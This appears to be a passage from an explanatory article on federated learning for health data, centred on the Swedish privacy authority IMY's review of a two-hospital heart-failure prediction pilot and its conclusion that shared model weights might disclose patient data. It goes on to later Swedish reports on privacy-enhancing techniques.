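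Accuracy on a single class also varies by chance. With 200 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so a fall to 70% is unlikely to be chance. But the model may have got worse at the class after a few rounds without the clients that hold examples of it. Averaging accuracy over several rounds reduces this problem. If the fall persists and coincides with missing updates, the server can wait for those clients, have them use another network or pick them more often. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this monitoring, because it doesn't hide from the server which clients failed to respond.

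### The Swedish hospital pilot

A system can pass all these tests and still face legal problems over what the participants can learn from one another. In autumn 2022, the Swedish privacy authority IMY advised two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, on a plan to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Each would train a model on its own patients' data and send the weights to a server, which would combine them and return the result. The project didn't use real patient data.

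In its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), IMY concluded that the weights might retain personal data and so disclose it to the other provider. That provider would have the trained model and its own patient data for comparison, so link encryption wouldn't have prevented the attack. The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls such an attack "possible, albeit cumbersome" and adds that the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to other forms of federated learning.

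IMY considered two attacks but reported no experiment with either. The first is membership inference, in which the attacker learns to recognize how the model responds to patients whose data it was trained on. In the second, the attacker changes an invented patient's details until the model predicts a return to hospital with near certainty, then treats the result as a probable training record. A near-certain prediction is weak evidence that the record was in the training data, because the model can give an equally certain prediction for a very ill patient whose data was not used in training.

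*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes IMY's concern as gradient inversion, but both attacks in IMY's report use the finished model, not captured updates. Showing that gradient inversion failed therefore wouldn't have addressed IMY's concern, and the providers would have needed to test the trained model for membership inference. Secure aggregation wouldn't have hidden the two providers' updates from each other, because each could subtract its own update from the total.

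IMY found that each provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients. Disclosure to the other provider was harder to justify because patient data are generally secret, and IMY didn't assess whether an exception applied. IMY did not ban the project, but according to Valadi and colleagues, the review was the reason it was not extended. IMY's report doesn't cover what happened afterwards, and *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, a page by AI Sweden, the national AI centre that supported the project, mentions no continuation.

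The report suggested investigating simpler models, less overtraining and differential privacy. Brännvall, Linge and Östman followed up by testing differential privacy and homomorphic encryption on standard textbook models in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data*. The legal status of secure aggregation was also unsettled. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), from another Swedish health project, called for guidelines and noted that even encrypted partial results might count as personal data.

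IMY has since put more emphasis on the benefits of such techniques. In *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025), it urged the government to fund research on privacy-enhancing technology and called for clearer guidance. It said that federated analysis lets organizations avoid sharing their data or collecting them in one place. But it warned that no technique gives complete protection, and it cited the pilot without revising its conclusion. In an April presentation, IMY (2026) again recommended privacy-enhancing techniques and said that trusted execution environments can make processing safer than traditional cloud services.

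Valadi and colleagues also describe a shift in Sweden's regulatory stance, but their source is a government inquiry, not IMY. The inquiry's report, *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), says public bodies should use these techniques more. It still cites IMY's pilot for the risk that models retain personal data, and concludes that federated learning needs to be combined with other protections. It also warns that federated learning is especially vulnerable if transfers between participants are poorly secured. IMY's assessment of the pilot had not examined this risk from outsiders.
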